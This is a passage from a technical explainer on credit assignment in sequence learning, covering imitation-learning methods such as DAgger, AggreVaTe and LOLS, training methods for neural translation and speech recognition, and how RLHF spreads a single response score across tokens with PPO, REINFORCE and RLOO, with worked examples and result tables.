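DAgger treats every wrong action alike, which Langford and Daumé's conference tutorial, *Advances in Structured Prediction*, describes as "No partial credit". If the reference policy would write "prices rose", DAgger counts "prices climbed" and "prices fell" as equally wrong. Ross and Bagnell give an example where this could do real harm, in which a learner is driving near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. DAgger may therefore choose a learner that drives off at once, because that learner can agree with the expert at almost every later step.

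Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe (from "aggregate values to imitate") measures the loss that follows each action. In each round, the learner generates an output up to a random position and takes an action there, possibly chosen at random. The reference policy then completes the output. AggreVaTe adds the prefix, the action and the resulting loss to its training data, then trains the next classifier on all the data so far to choose actions with low expected loss.

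With enough rounds of a no-regret method, the learner's expected loss is at most

$$L(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}) + T\,\epsilon_{\text{class}},$$

where $L(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the reference policy's loss and $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost of the best available classifier's choices, compared with the best action at each prefix. The factor $u$ has gone. A poor word that costs 0.01 now counts as 0.01, whereas DAgger's bound charges every mistake at the highest rate.

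When the loss counts wrong tags, all mistakes cost the same, and AggreVaTe's costs add nothing to DAgger's labels.

AggreVaTe uses the same costs as the shortcut in the SEARN experiments. Ross and Bagnell showed that SEARN with this shortcut is a special case of AggreVaTe with a particular way of updating the mixture, which gave a theoretical guarantee to what had been a heuristic.

Sampling these costs takes far more work than collecting DAgger's labels. One output gives DAgger a label at each of $T$ prefixes, while one completion gives AggreVaTe the cost of a single action at a single prefix. If the learner explores actions uniformly at random and fits the costs by regression, the error term in Ross and Bagnell's bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is a factor of about 220. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with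 DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe.

### When the learner cannot finish as well

In the maths problem, AggreVaTe trains the learner to take A because A is better when the reference policy completes the solution, even though B is better when the learner completes it. If the learner never gets better at finishing, it will succeed 40% of the time, whereas always taking B would have given it a 60% success rate. A is the right choice only if the learner can also learn to finish as the reference policy does. This assumption fails in Ross and Bagnell's driving example, where no policy available to the learner can stay on the narrow cliff road.

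The reference policy may also be poor in its own right. Chang and colleagues, in their 2015 work on structured prediction, give the example of a website that wants to improve its page layout. The only reference policy is the system already in use, and a guarantee of doing almost as well as that system is useless. Their algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), does the following for each training example:

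1. The learner generates an output, which gives a prefix at every position.
2. At each prefix, try every possible action.
3. Complete the output after each action, using the reference policy with probability $\beta$ and the learner otherwise. The chosen policy makes all the remaining decisions, whereas SEARN's mixture can switch policies partway through.
4. Turn the resulting losses into costs, as SEARN does.
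5. Update the learner on the costs from all positions, and go on to the next example.

Chang and colleagues compared this design with the alternatives:

| Roll-in | Roll-out by reference policy | Roll-out by mixture | Roll-out by learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Learner | Not locally optimal | Good (LOLS) | Reinforcement learning |

"Inconsistent" means that the learner can do perfectly on its training examples and still perform badly when it runs by itself. In an example from Langford and Daumé's slides, action $a$ leads to a state where the two possible next actions have losses of 0 and 10, and action $b$ leads to one where they have losses of 0 and 100. The reference policy takes $a$, but it would also choose correctly after $b$, so its roll-outs give both first actions a loss of 0. The learner may therefore learn to take $b$.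 The reference policy never generates a prefix containing $b$, so the learner has no training for the state that follows, and guessing there gives an expected loss of 50. Learner roll-outs don't solve the problem in general. In another example, the learner cannot distinguish the two first actions, so it takes $b$ half the time, again without training for the state that follows.

If the learner does the roll-in and the reference policy does the roll-out, the learner sees its own mistakes but may get stuck in a poor policy. A policy is locally optimal if changing any one of its decisions would not improve it. In Chang and colleagues' counterexample, with 0.1 for their small constant, the final losses are:

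| First action | Then $c$ | Then $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| $b$ | 1.1 | 0 |

The reference policy always chooses $c$ as the second action, so its roll-outs give losses of 1 for $a$ and 1.1 for $b$. The learner therefore takes $a$, then correctly learns to prefer $d$, and ends with a loss of 0.9. It can't distinguish the state after $a$ from the state after $b$, so it would also choose $d$ after $b$, for a loss of 0. The reference roll-outs don't show this because they always continue with $c$.

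Learner roll-outs would reveal it, but using them alone discards the information in the reference policy and turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder if the learner starts out weak. Suppose the learner succeeds 0.1% of the time after one action and 0.2% after another. It takes about 12,000 completions after each action before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

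The mixture combines the two kinds of evidence. In the maths problem, the preference flips from A to B at the same point as under SEARN's mixture, when the learner produces more than half of the completions. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Chang and colleagues used in their experiments, both steps lead to success 70% of the time, so any change in how often the learner succeeds after one of them would make one step preferable to the other.

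### What mixing guarantees

Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the policies learned during training, and let $G_t$ be the amount by which its expected loss would fall if it made the best available choices at position $t$ and kept its other decisions as they were. Chang and colleagues prove that

$$\beta\,\bigl[L(\bar\pi) - L(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr] + (1-\beta)\sum_{t} G_t \;\le\; T\delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the learner's choices fall short during training. If the reference policy is optimal, neither term on the left can be negative. A small $\delta$ then means that the learner is close to the reference policy and also close to locally optimal. If the reference policy is poor, the first term can be negative, which leaves room for large $G_t$. But in that case the learner has already overtaken the reference policy.

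$\delta$ doesn't always shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the learner's policy. It is the difference between the expected loss of one action under the roll-out mixture and the average of two separate minimums, one under each roll-out policy. In the maths problem with $\beta = 0.5$, both first steps have an expected loss of 0.3. The lowest loss is 0 under reference roll-outs (from step A) and 0.4 under learner roll-outs (from step B), which averages 0.2. The gap is therefore 0.1 whichever first step the learner takes, as long as the success rates stay the same.

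Reaching local optimality can also take a very long time. Chang and colleagues constructed problems with $T$ decisions in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of $2^T$ updates from a bad starting policy, or about a million when $T = 20$. Their construction does not apply when the loss is the number of wrong tags.

### Experiments with poor reference policies

Chang and colleagues tested all six combinations on dependency parsing with three reference policies. The optimal one was Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle. The suboptimal one, which had been the default before dynamic oracles, took the correct action when it was obvious and otherwise an arbitrary legal one. The bad one always took an arbitrary legal action. The scores are percentages of words with the correct head:

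| Reference policy | Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixture roll-out | Learner roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Reference | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learner | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | Reference | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Suboptimal | Learner | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Reference | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learner | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Learner roll-ins beat reference roll-ins in eight of the nine comparisons. With learner roll-ins, replacing the optimal reference policy with the bad one lowered the score by about 15 points for reference roll-outs but only about one point for LOLS. The combination of learner roll-ins and learner roll-outs makes no use of the reference policy, yet its score varied from 86.8 to 87.5, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The difference between 90.7 and 90.5 in the optimal case is smaller than that variation, so it means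 little.

Mixing roll-outs from an arbitrary reference policy with the learner's own gave 89.4, compared with 87.5 for learner roll-outs alone. This gain is hard to explain by the quality of the reference policy, since an arbitrary policy doesn't use the correct parse. The extra variety in the completions may have helped, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Results on the other two tasks supported mixing less strongly. On a classification task with a bad reference policy, replacing reference roll-ins with learner roll-ins cut the average cost from 1.670 to 0.266 under reference roll-outs, and the choice of roll-out then made no difference. On part-of-speech tagging, where the reference policy's costs are exact, reference roll-outs scored 95.6% and LOLS 94.1%. SEARN scored 94.9% on tagging, above LOLS, although Chang and colleagues write that LOLS significantly outperformed SEARN on all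 tasks. On parsing, SEARN scored well below LOLS, with 84.0, 81.1 and 63.4 for the three reference policies. SEARN and LOLS differ in training procedure as well as roll-outs, so comparing them can't isolate the value of LOLS's mixture.

For the website problem, where each page shown to a visitor yields only one score, Chang and colleagues proposed a variant that tries a single random action at a random position, and does so on only a small share of examples. It then completes the output and observes the loss. It multiplies this loss by $K$, the number of possible actions, and records zero for the actions it didn't try. These estimates are correct on average, and the variant has its own regret guarantee. But with 50,000 possible tokens, the estimate for any one token is zero except about once in 50,000 trials, when it is 50,000 times the observed loss.

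## What became of these ideas in neural sequence models?

When Chang and colleagues published LOLS in 2015, recurrent neural networks were replacing older methods in translation and other structured prediction tasks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, summarises the prefix in a vector, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers usually trained these networks by maximum likelihood, giving the network a correct prefix and raising the probability of the correct next token. This is imitation without roll-outs, in which the reference policy produces every prefix.

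In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two weaknesses of this procedure. The network never trains on its own mistakes, a problem they named "exposure bias". The loss also applies to one word at a time, whereas users judge the finished text, for example by its BLEU score. Some later methods addressed only one of these problems.

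### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a way to expose a network to its own mistakes during training with little extra computation. At each position in a training sentence, the network receives either the correct previous token or one that it generated itself, chosen at random. The probability of receiving the correct token, $\epsilon$, starts near 1 and falls during training. At position $t$, the network always learns to predict the $t$-th token of the correct output, whatever the prefix contains.

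Ranzato and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the correct sentence is "walk", so the network learns to write "I took a walk walk". DAgger would query the reference policy at the new prefix, and a good one would end the sentence there. Bengio and colleagues cited both SEARN and Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle for parsing, but text generation had no such oracle. According to Ranzato and colleagues, finding the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable.

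Scheduled sampling's fixed target, the reference token at each position, is correct if the loss counts the positions with a wrong token, because the best fifth token is then the same whatever the first four were. For that loss, scheduled sampling is close to DAgger. It approximates DAgger poorly when one missing or extra word shifts the rest of the sentence.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, raised a deeper objection. Suppose half the training sentences are "thank you" and the other half are "excuse me". If the network generates the first word itself, that word has no connection with the training sentence that supplies the second. After "thank", the target is therefore "you" half the time and "me" half the time. With a fixed $\epsilon$, and a network that gets the first word's frequencies right, the best prediction under this training is

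$$P(\text{you} \mid \text{thank}) = \epsilon + \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.5$ this is 75%, so a quarter of the generated sentences would be "thank me" or "excuse you". At $\epsilon = 0$, half would be. Maximum likelihood would learn the correct 100%. The method is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't learn the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. The objection is weaker when the input determines a single correct output, as in most parsing, because the second word then doesn't depend on which training sentence was drawn.

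Scheduled sampling worked well in image captioning, even though the objection should matter there because one image has many good captions. It raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6 and contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Huszár suspected that it worked because training had stopped before the network reached the flawed optimum. When Bengio and colleagues used the network's own tokens from the start of training, BLEU fell to 11.2. When they replaced correct tokens with random words instead, BLEU was 29.2. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from noise in the prefixes, which can reduce overfitting, but most of it required the network's own tokens.

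### One score for the whole output

Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train directly on the final score and started from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The network generates a sentence, and the algorithm weights each token by $R - b_t$, where $R$ is the sentence's score and $b_t$ is a prediction of that score from the prefix. This is the noisy single-sample estimate from the maths problem, where a good first step was penalized for a later mistake.

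REINFORCE failed on its own because a randomly initialised network with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. The MIXER algorithm therefore starts from a network trained by maximum likelihood. At first it applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, with the correct words as the prefix. It then extends the REINFORCE portion backwards in stages until it covers the whole sentence. In learning-to-search terms, the reference policy does the roll-in and the learner completes the sentence, with the roll-in getting shorter as the learner improves.

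The results without beam search were:

| Task and measure | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

On translation, scheduled sampling achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain without using the final score. Using the final score helped much more on summarisation, but the improvement was specific to the measure used in training. A summariser trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 from ordinary maximum likelihood training, while one trained on BLEU reached 9.3.

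Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the noise by comparing many translations of the same sentence. Their method samples up to 100 translations, adds the correct one, and removes duplicates. It then minimises the average loss over this set $S$, with weights

$$q(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y' \mid x)^\alpha},$$

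where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour translations that the network already considers likely. Differentiating this average shows that a translation becomes more likely if its loss is below the weighted average and less likely if it is above.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the objective with three translations that have losses of $-1.0$, $-0.3$ and $-0.5$. If their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average loss is $-0.5$. Training therefore favours the first translation, penalises the second, and neither favours nor penalises the third. The objective compares whole translations, so training favours a bad word in the first translation as much as the good words around it.

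### Predicting the score still to be gained

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each possible next token. The network that generates the text is the actor. If $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for token $a$ after prefix $s$, the actor's update follows

$$\sum_t \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\hat{Q}(s_t, a).$$

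The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the update includes tokens that the actor didn't choose. The critic supplies the values of all the tokens at once, without a roll-out for each.

The critic predicts how much the actor will add to the score if it writes $a$ and then continues as usual. Bahdanau and colleagues score every prefix and reward each token with the resulting change. If three successive prefixes score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the rewards are 0.10, 0.20 and $-0.05$, which add up to the final score of 0.25. This requires a measure that can score partial outputs, such as BLEU, so it doesn't work with a check of the final answer to a maths problem.

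The critic learns from sentences the actor generates. Its target for each token is the immediate reward plus the average of its own predictions at the next position, weighted by the actor's probabilities. The critic also receives the correct translation as input, which is possible because the critic is needed only during training. Like a reference policy, it uses the correct translation, but its values describe how well the actor would do rather than how well an expert would.

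These values were hard to learn. The critic sometimes greatly overestimated tokens that the actor almost never chose, so Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulled its predictions towards their mean. Training also failed unless a slowly updated copy of the critic supplied the predictions used in the training targets.

On a large English–French dataset, Bahdanau and colleagues' method raised BLEU from 29.3 to 30.9 when the actor picked the most likely word at each step. With beam search, BLEU rose only from 30.7 to 31.1. Shen and colleagues had improved a different baseline on this task from 29.9 to 31.3 with beam search, but they used up to 100 sampled translations per sentence, while Bahdanau and colleagues used one.

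Bahdanau and colleagues also tested a version of REINFORCE that used the critic only to compute the baseline $b_t$. On the large dataset it scored 29.8, a point below the full method. On the smaller German–English dataset that Ranzato and colleagues had used, it scored 22.2, ahead of the full method's 21.7. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the noisier updates reduced overfitting on the smaller dataset. If so, a higher test score on that dataset is weak evidence for better credit assignment.

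### Roll-outs for neural networks

*SEARNN*, by Rémi Leblond and colleagues, used SEARN's measured costs to train recurrent networks. It turns the costs $c(a)$ of the candidate tokens at each position into a target distribution proportional to $e^{-\alpha c(a)}$ and trains the network to match it. For translation they set $\alpha$ to 200, so a token whose cost is 0.01 above the lowest gets about 0.14 times the best token's target probability, whereas maximum likelihood would give it none.

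Trying every token at each position was infeasible for translation. The German–English dataset has an English vocabulary of 22,822 words and an average English sentence of 17.5 words, so an average sentence would require about 400,000 completions, and one pass through the 153,000 sentence pairs would require about 61 billion. Leblond and colleagues instead tried 25 tokens at each position, which reduced the total to about 67 million. Fifteen were the network's most likely predictions, and ten came from nearby positions in the correct translation, because translation systems often skip or repeat words.

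This raised BLEU from 24.8 to 26.8. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, raised the baseline to 27.4, and SEARNN then reached 28.2. Dropout alone therefore helped more than the roll-outs did, and it reduced their benefit from 2.0 points to 0.8. (Both plain baselines also score well above MIXER's 20.7 on the same data, which shows how much the choice of network matters in these comparisons.)

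All the prefixes in this experiment came from correct translations, so the improvement came from the costs and not from practice at recovering from mistakes. Leblond and colleagues had first tried the network's own prefixes, as LOLS recommends, but the results were poor. One possible reason is that their reference policy, which tried appending each possible ending of the correct translation and chose the one with the most word overlap, was too crude to give useful completions after a bad prefix. Scheduled sampling didn't help either, although it had helped Ranzato and colleagues, who used a weaker baseline. The original SEARN experiments had tested the reverse, with the learner's prefixes but no learner roll-outs.

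*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun et al., 2017) made AggreVaTe differentiable, so that gradient descent could train a neural policy with it. Its basic update has the same form as the actor-critic update above, except that $Q$ measures the outcome when the reference policy finishes the sequence. In the maths problem, the update therefore favours A, whereas the actor-critic update would favour B. The method assumes access to a near-optimal source of costs-to-go during training, which translation lacked.

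### Exact costs for edit distance

Speech recognition had a loss for which such a source exists. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, showed how to compute the exact cost-to-go of every token after any prefix, without roll-outs:

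1. Let the network generate an output.
2. For each prefix of that output, compute its edit distance to every prefix of the correct output.
3. Find the smallest of these distances. Copying the rest of the correct output from that point adds no further edits, so this is the lowest final distance still attainable.
4. Take the next token of the correct output at every point that achieves the minimum. Train the network to give these tokens equal probability.

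Suppose the correct word is SUNDAY and the network has written SA. SA is one edit away from the prefixes S and SU, and further from every other prefix of SUNDAY. The best next letters are therefore U, which can lead to SAUNDAY, and N, which can lead to SANDAY, because both words are one edit from SUNDAY. Any other letter adds one more edit.

This fixes the problem with scheduled sampling, because the target depends on what the network has already written. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk home" and the network has written "I took a walk home", scheduled sampling trains it to write "home" again, whereas optimal completion distillation trains it to stop. But exact costs inherit any flaws in the loss used to compute them. In the shorter example, "I took a walk" and "I took a walk walk" are both one edit away from "I took a long walk", so the method treats stopping and repeating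 "walk" as equally good.

On a standard test of read newspaper text, training with maximum likelihood gave a word error rate of 10.6%, scheduled sampling 10.2%, and optimal completion distillation 9.3%. On the clean part of Librispeech, a larger collection of recorded audiobooks, optimal completion distillation reduced the error rate from 5.7% to 4.5%.

Sabour and colleagues also ran scheduled sampling with the network's own tokens throughout training, so that both methods trained only on generated prefixes. Scheduled sampling had a word error rate of 35.6%. The comparison is strong evidence that training on the learner's prefixes requires targets that fit them. Crediting all the best tokens also mattered. When their method targeted only one of them, its error rate was 10.2% or 12.7%, depending on how it broke ties.

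At each position, the calculation takes time proportional to the vocabulary size plus the sentence length, whereas complete roll-outs take time proportional to the product of the two. However, the calculation relies on the structure of edit distance and doesn't extend to measures such as BLEU.

### Did reinforcement learning teach translation models anything new?

By 2020, sequence-level training had produced many small improvements in translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Leshem Choshen and colleagues questioned where these improvements came from. They proved that a common form of minimum risk training doesn't optimise the expected score, because of its rescaled weights $q(y)$. In the extreme case of a sample with only one translation, the weight is always 1, so the update is zero however good the translation is. They also found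 that REINFORCE would take impractically long to make a good word the network's first choice unless the word was already near the top of its ranking.

In one test, "On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" (Choshen et al., 2020) replaced the BLEU reward with a constant, so that every translation earned the same reward. BLEU improved by about as much as it had with the BLEU reward. Because a constant reward contains no information about quality, the paper suggested that training had mainly made the network's probabilities more peaked, with more weight on words that were already likely.

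*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) was a reply to Choshen and colleagues, who had shown that a rise in BLEU does not prove that a network learned from its reward. In it, Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer tested a wider range of settings, including adapting a translation system to a new kind of text. The results depended heavily on how widely the network explored and how the rewards were scaled. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found evidence against the claim that peaked probabilities explain the gains. Their results make it unlikely that the reward is generally irrelevant. A constant-reward control is an easy way to check whether the network learned from its reward in a particular experiment.

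### How much do compounding errors harm generated text?

Scheduled sampling and its successors were based on the assumption that exposure bias was a serious problem. Their good results don't establish this, since the noise they add to prefixes can also help by reducing overfitting. Tianxing He and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021). They had language models continue both human-written prefixes and prefixes the models had generated themselves. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations of human text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with the length of the prefix. They found only a limited difference, which didn't seem to grow with length, and the models often recovered from poor prefixes.

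However, Kushal Arora and colleagues found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) that a language model's errors grew faster than the length of its text, and that this went along with worse text. They used the theory behind DAgger to compare the model's accumulated error with its error rate on human-written prefixes. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's predictions, can't detect the problem because researchers compute it on human-written prefixes.

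The two papers measure different things. He and colleagues compared the quality of continuations, while Arora and colleagues compared the accumulated error with the error predicted from the model's accuracy on human text. A model can produce more errors than predicted and still write a reasonable next paragraph. The type of text probably matters too. He and colleagues studied open-ended generation, where a story can continue sensibly after an odd sentence. In a calculation, a wrong intermediate result usually makes the final answer wrong unless the model corrects it.

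## Why did RLHF begin with one score per response?

Translation researchers could train on BLEU because each sentence in their data came with a correct translation. A request for advice or a summary has no single correct answer, and word overlap is a poor guide to quality. RLHF uses human judgement instead. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly.

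### From comparisons to one number

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to GPT-2, an early language model. In the first experiments, labellers struggled to rate texts consistently on a numerical scale. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, so the team showed each labeller four texts and asked for the best one. Showing four texts instead of two also made better use of the time labellers spent reading the prompt.

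Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. It predicts the probability that a person prefers $y$ to another summary $y'$ as

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y'))}}.$$

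Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a difference of 2 to 88%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.

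Comparing whole responses lets a labeller weigh an invented fact against a clumsy sentence without needing a formula. But the comparison doesn't record why the labeller preferred one response. If a summary loses because of one false sentence, the reward model can learn this only from other comparisons with similar errors. The data are also noisy, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

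### The reward at each token

The reward model scores only complete responses, but RLHF also applies a penalty at every token. If $\pi_0$ is the frozen starting model and $T$ is the position of the last token, the reward for token $a_t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token to which the learner gives twice the starting model's probability has a penalty of about 0.07. A token with half the starting model's probability earns a bonus of the same size. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the rewards add up to

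$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to encourage the learner to keep trying varied responses and to keep those responses similar to the ones the reward model was trained on.

### How PPO spreads the score backwards

PPO, the algorithm used in all three of these projects, gets a more informative signal from a second network that predicts the value of each prefix. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started this value network from the reward model. During training, it learns to predict how much reward is still to come, which includes the final score. PPO then compares its predictions before and after each token:

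$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is zero once the response is complete. If the predictions are accurate, $\delta_t$ is exactly the token's advantage. If they aren't, PPO can rely more on the rewards that actually followed. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, does this by adding up later changes with decreasing weights:

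$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The formula also allows a discount on later rewards, but these RLHF systems don't use one. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate depends only on the immediate change in predicted value. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$.

In the maths problem with two first steps, choosing B raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, but the solution then failed. If we treat everything after B as one step and ignore the KL penalty, the chance of success changes by $+0.1$ and then by $-0.6$. The estimated advantage of B is therefore $0.1 - 0.6\lambda$, which is $+0.1$ at $\lambda = 0$ and $-0.5$ at $\lambda = 1$.

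A low $\lambda$ works well here because the predictions are correct. If the value network wrongly predicted 0.4 after B, the estimate at $\lambda = 0$ would be $-0.1$ every time, and sampling more responses wouldn't correct it. At $\lambda = 1$, an individual estimate can be far off, but the average is still $+0.1$.

In a long response, the weights also limit how far the final score directly affects earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error at the last token has about 8% of its full weight fifty tokens earlier and 0.6% a hundred tokens earlier. The signal at the start of a 500-token response therefore depends almost entirely on the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) points out that an accurate value network is hard to train when the only score arrives at the end.

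### Why one weight for every token works on average

Training can also do without a value network and give every token the same weight. The learner's objective is its expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

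$R$ also depends on $\theta$ through the KL penalty, but the extra term averages to zero. Every token in the response has the same weight, $R$. This is the REINFORCE update that Ranzato and colleagues applied to translation, without the baseline they subtracted.

To see why a shared weight is enough, consider one prefix $s_t$. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

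Subtracting a baseline from $R$ therefore doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on $a_t$ or anything after it. One such baseline is $V(x)$, the expected reward for the prompt, which gives every token the weight $R - V(x)$. The average of $R$ over all responses that begin with $s_t$ and $a_t$ is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so the average update is the same as if each token were weighted by its exact advantage, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$.

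This holds only for the average, as the failed attempt through B shows.

### Why the noise grows with length

Suppose a model writes a response of $T$ tokens, choosing each from two options with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the first token is right and 0 otherwise. Each position has its own parameter, the log-odds of choosing the first option.

The expected reward is 0.5, so the shared weight is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The derivative of $\log\pi_\theta$ at each position is also $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, depending on the choice. At the first position, the signs always match, so the update is $+0.25$, which is correct. At every other position, the update is $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ at random. It averages to zero but has a variance of $1/16$.

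The total variance is therefore $(T-1)/16$, while the square of the correct update is $1/16$. In a 500-token response, the variance is 499 times the squared update, so it takes about 500 responses to average the noise down to the size of the signal. With exact advantages, the other 499 updates would be zero and one response would be enough.

Real models share parameters between positions, and usually many tokens affect the result. But the same problem remains, because each token's update includes the effects of all the others. Schulman and colleagues give this as the reason variance increases with the length of a task.

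### Treating the response as one action

Ouyang and colleagues described their set-up as a "bandit environment", a term for problems with one choice and one reward. Yet they trained with PPO, which treats each token as a separate action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for treating the whole response as one action during training too. Appending a token has a known result, and only the complete response receives a meaningful reward, so they saw no need to estimate the value of partial responses.

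They argue that variance is less of a problem in RLHF because the language model is already well trained when RLHF starts. At most positions, it gives almost all the probability to a few tokens, and predictable tokens add little noise. In the two-option example, a token with a probability of 99% contributes about 25 times less variance than one with a probability of 50%. If the 499 irrelevant tokens were all this predictable, the squared size of the noise would be about 20 times that of the signal, instead of 499 times. Variance depends on the number of uncertain choices as well as on length, which also helps explain why REINFORCE failed when Ranzato and colleagues started from a randomly initialised network.

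Ahmadian and colleagues first varied $\lambda$ in PPO. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, so the value network's errors did more harm than the noise it was meant to reduce. PPO also clips its updates, limiting how far a token's probability can move while the algorithm reuses a batch of responses. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it slightly improved the results.

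They then tested REINFORCE with the average reward over training as its baseline, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares $k$ responses to the same prompt. RLOO gives every token in response $i$ the weight

$$R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The other responses are used to estimate the prompt's expected reward without a value network. Response $i$ does not affect its own baseline, so the average update is still correct. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to one from the dataset. The trained models were Pythia and Llama, and the tasks were summarisation and dialogue.

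| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The fairest test of the one-action view compares REINFORCE with the token-level policy gradient, which learns a baseline for each prefix but otherwise relies on the actual reward. REINFORCE did better by 0.3 to 3.0 points, so modelling partial responses brought no benefit. PPO trailed the token-level method by 2.8 to 20.3 points, so most of its deficit came from its other features or settings. The largest gap may reflect an unusually poor run, since PPO's dialogue responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses.

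These results show that a learned value network can be worse than none, but accurate credit for each token could still be useful. The responses were also too short to test the variance argument at the length of a modern reasoning trace.

### Comparing responses in a group

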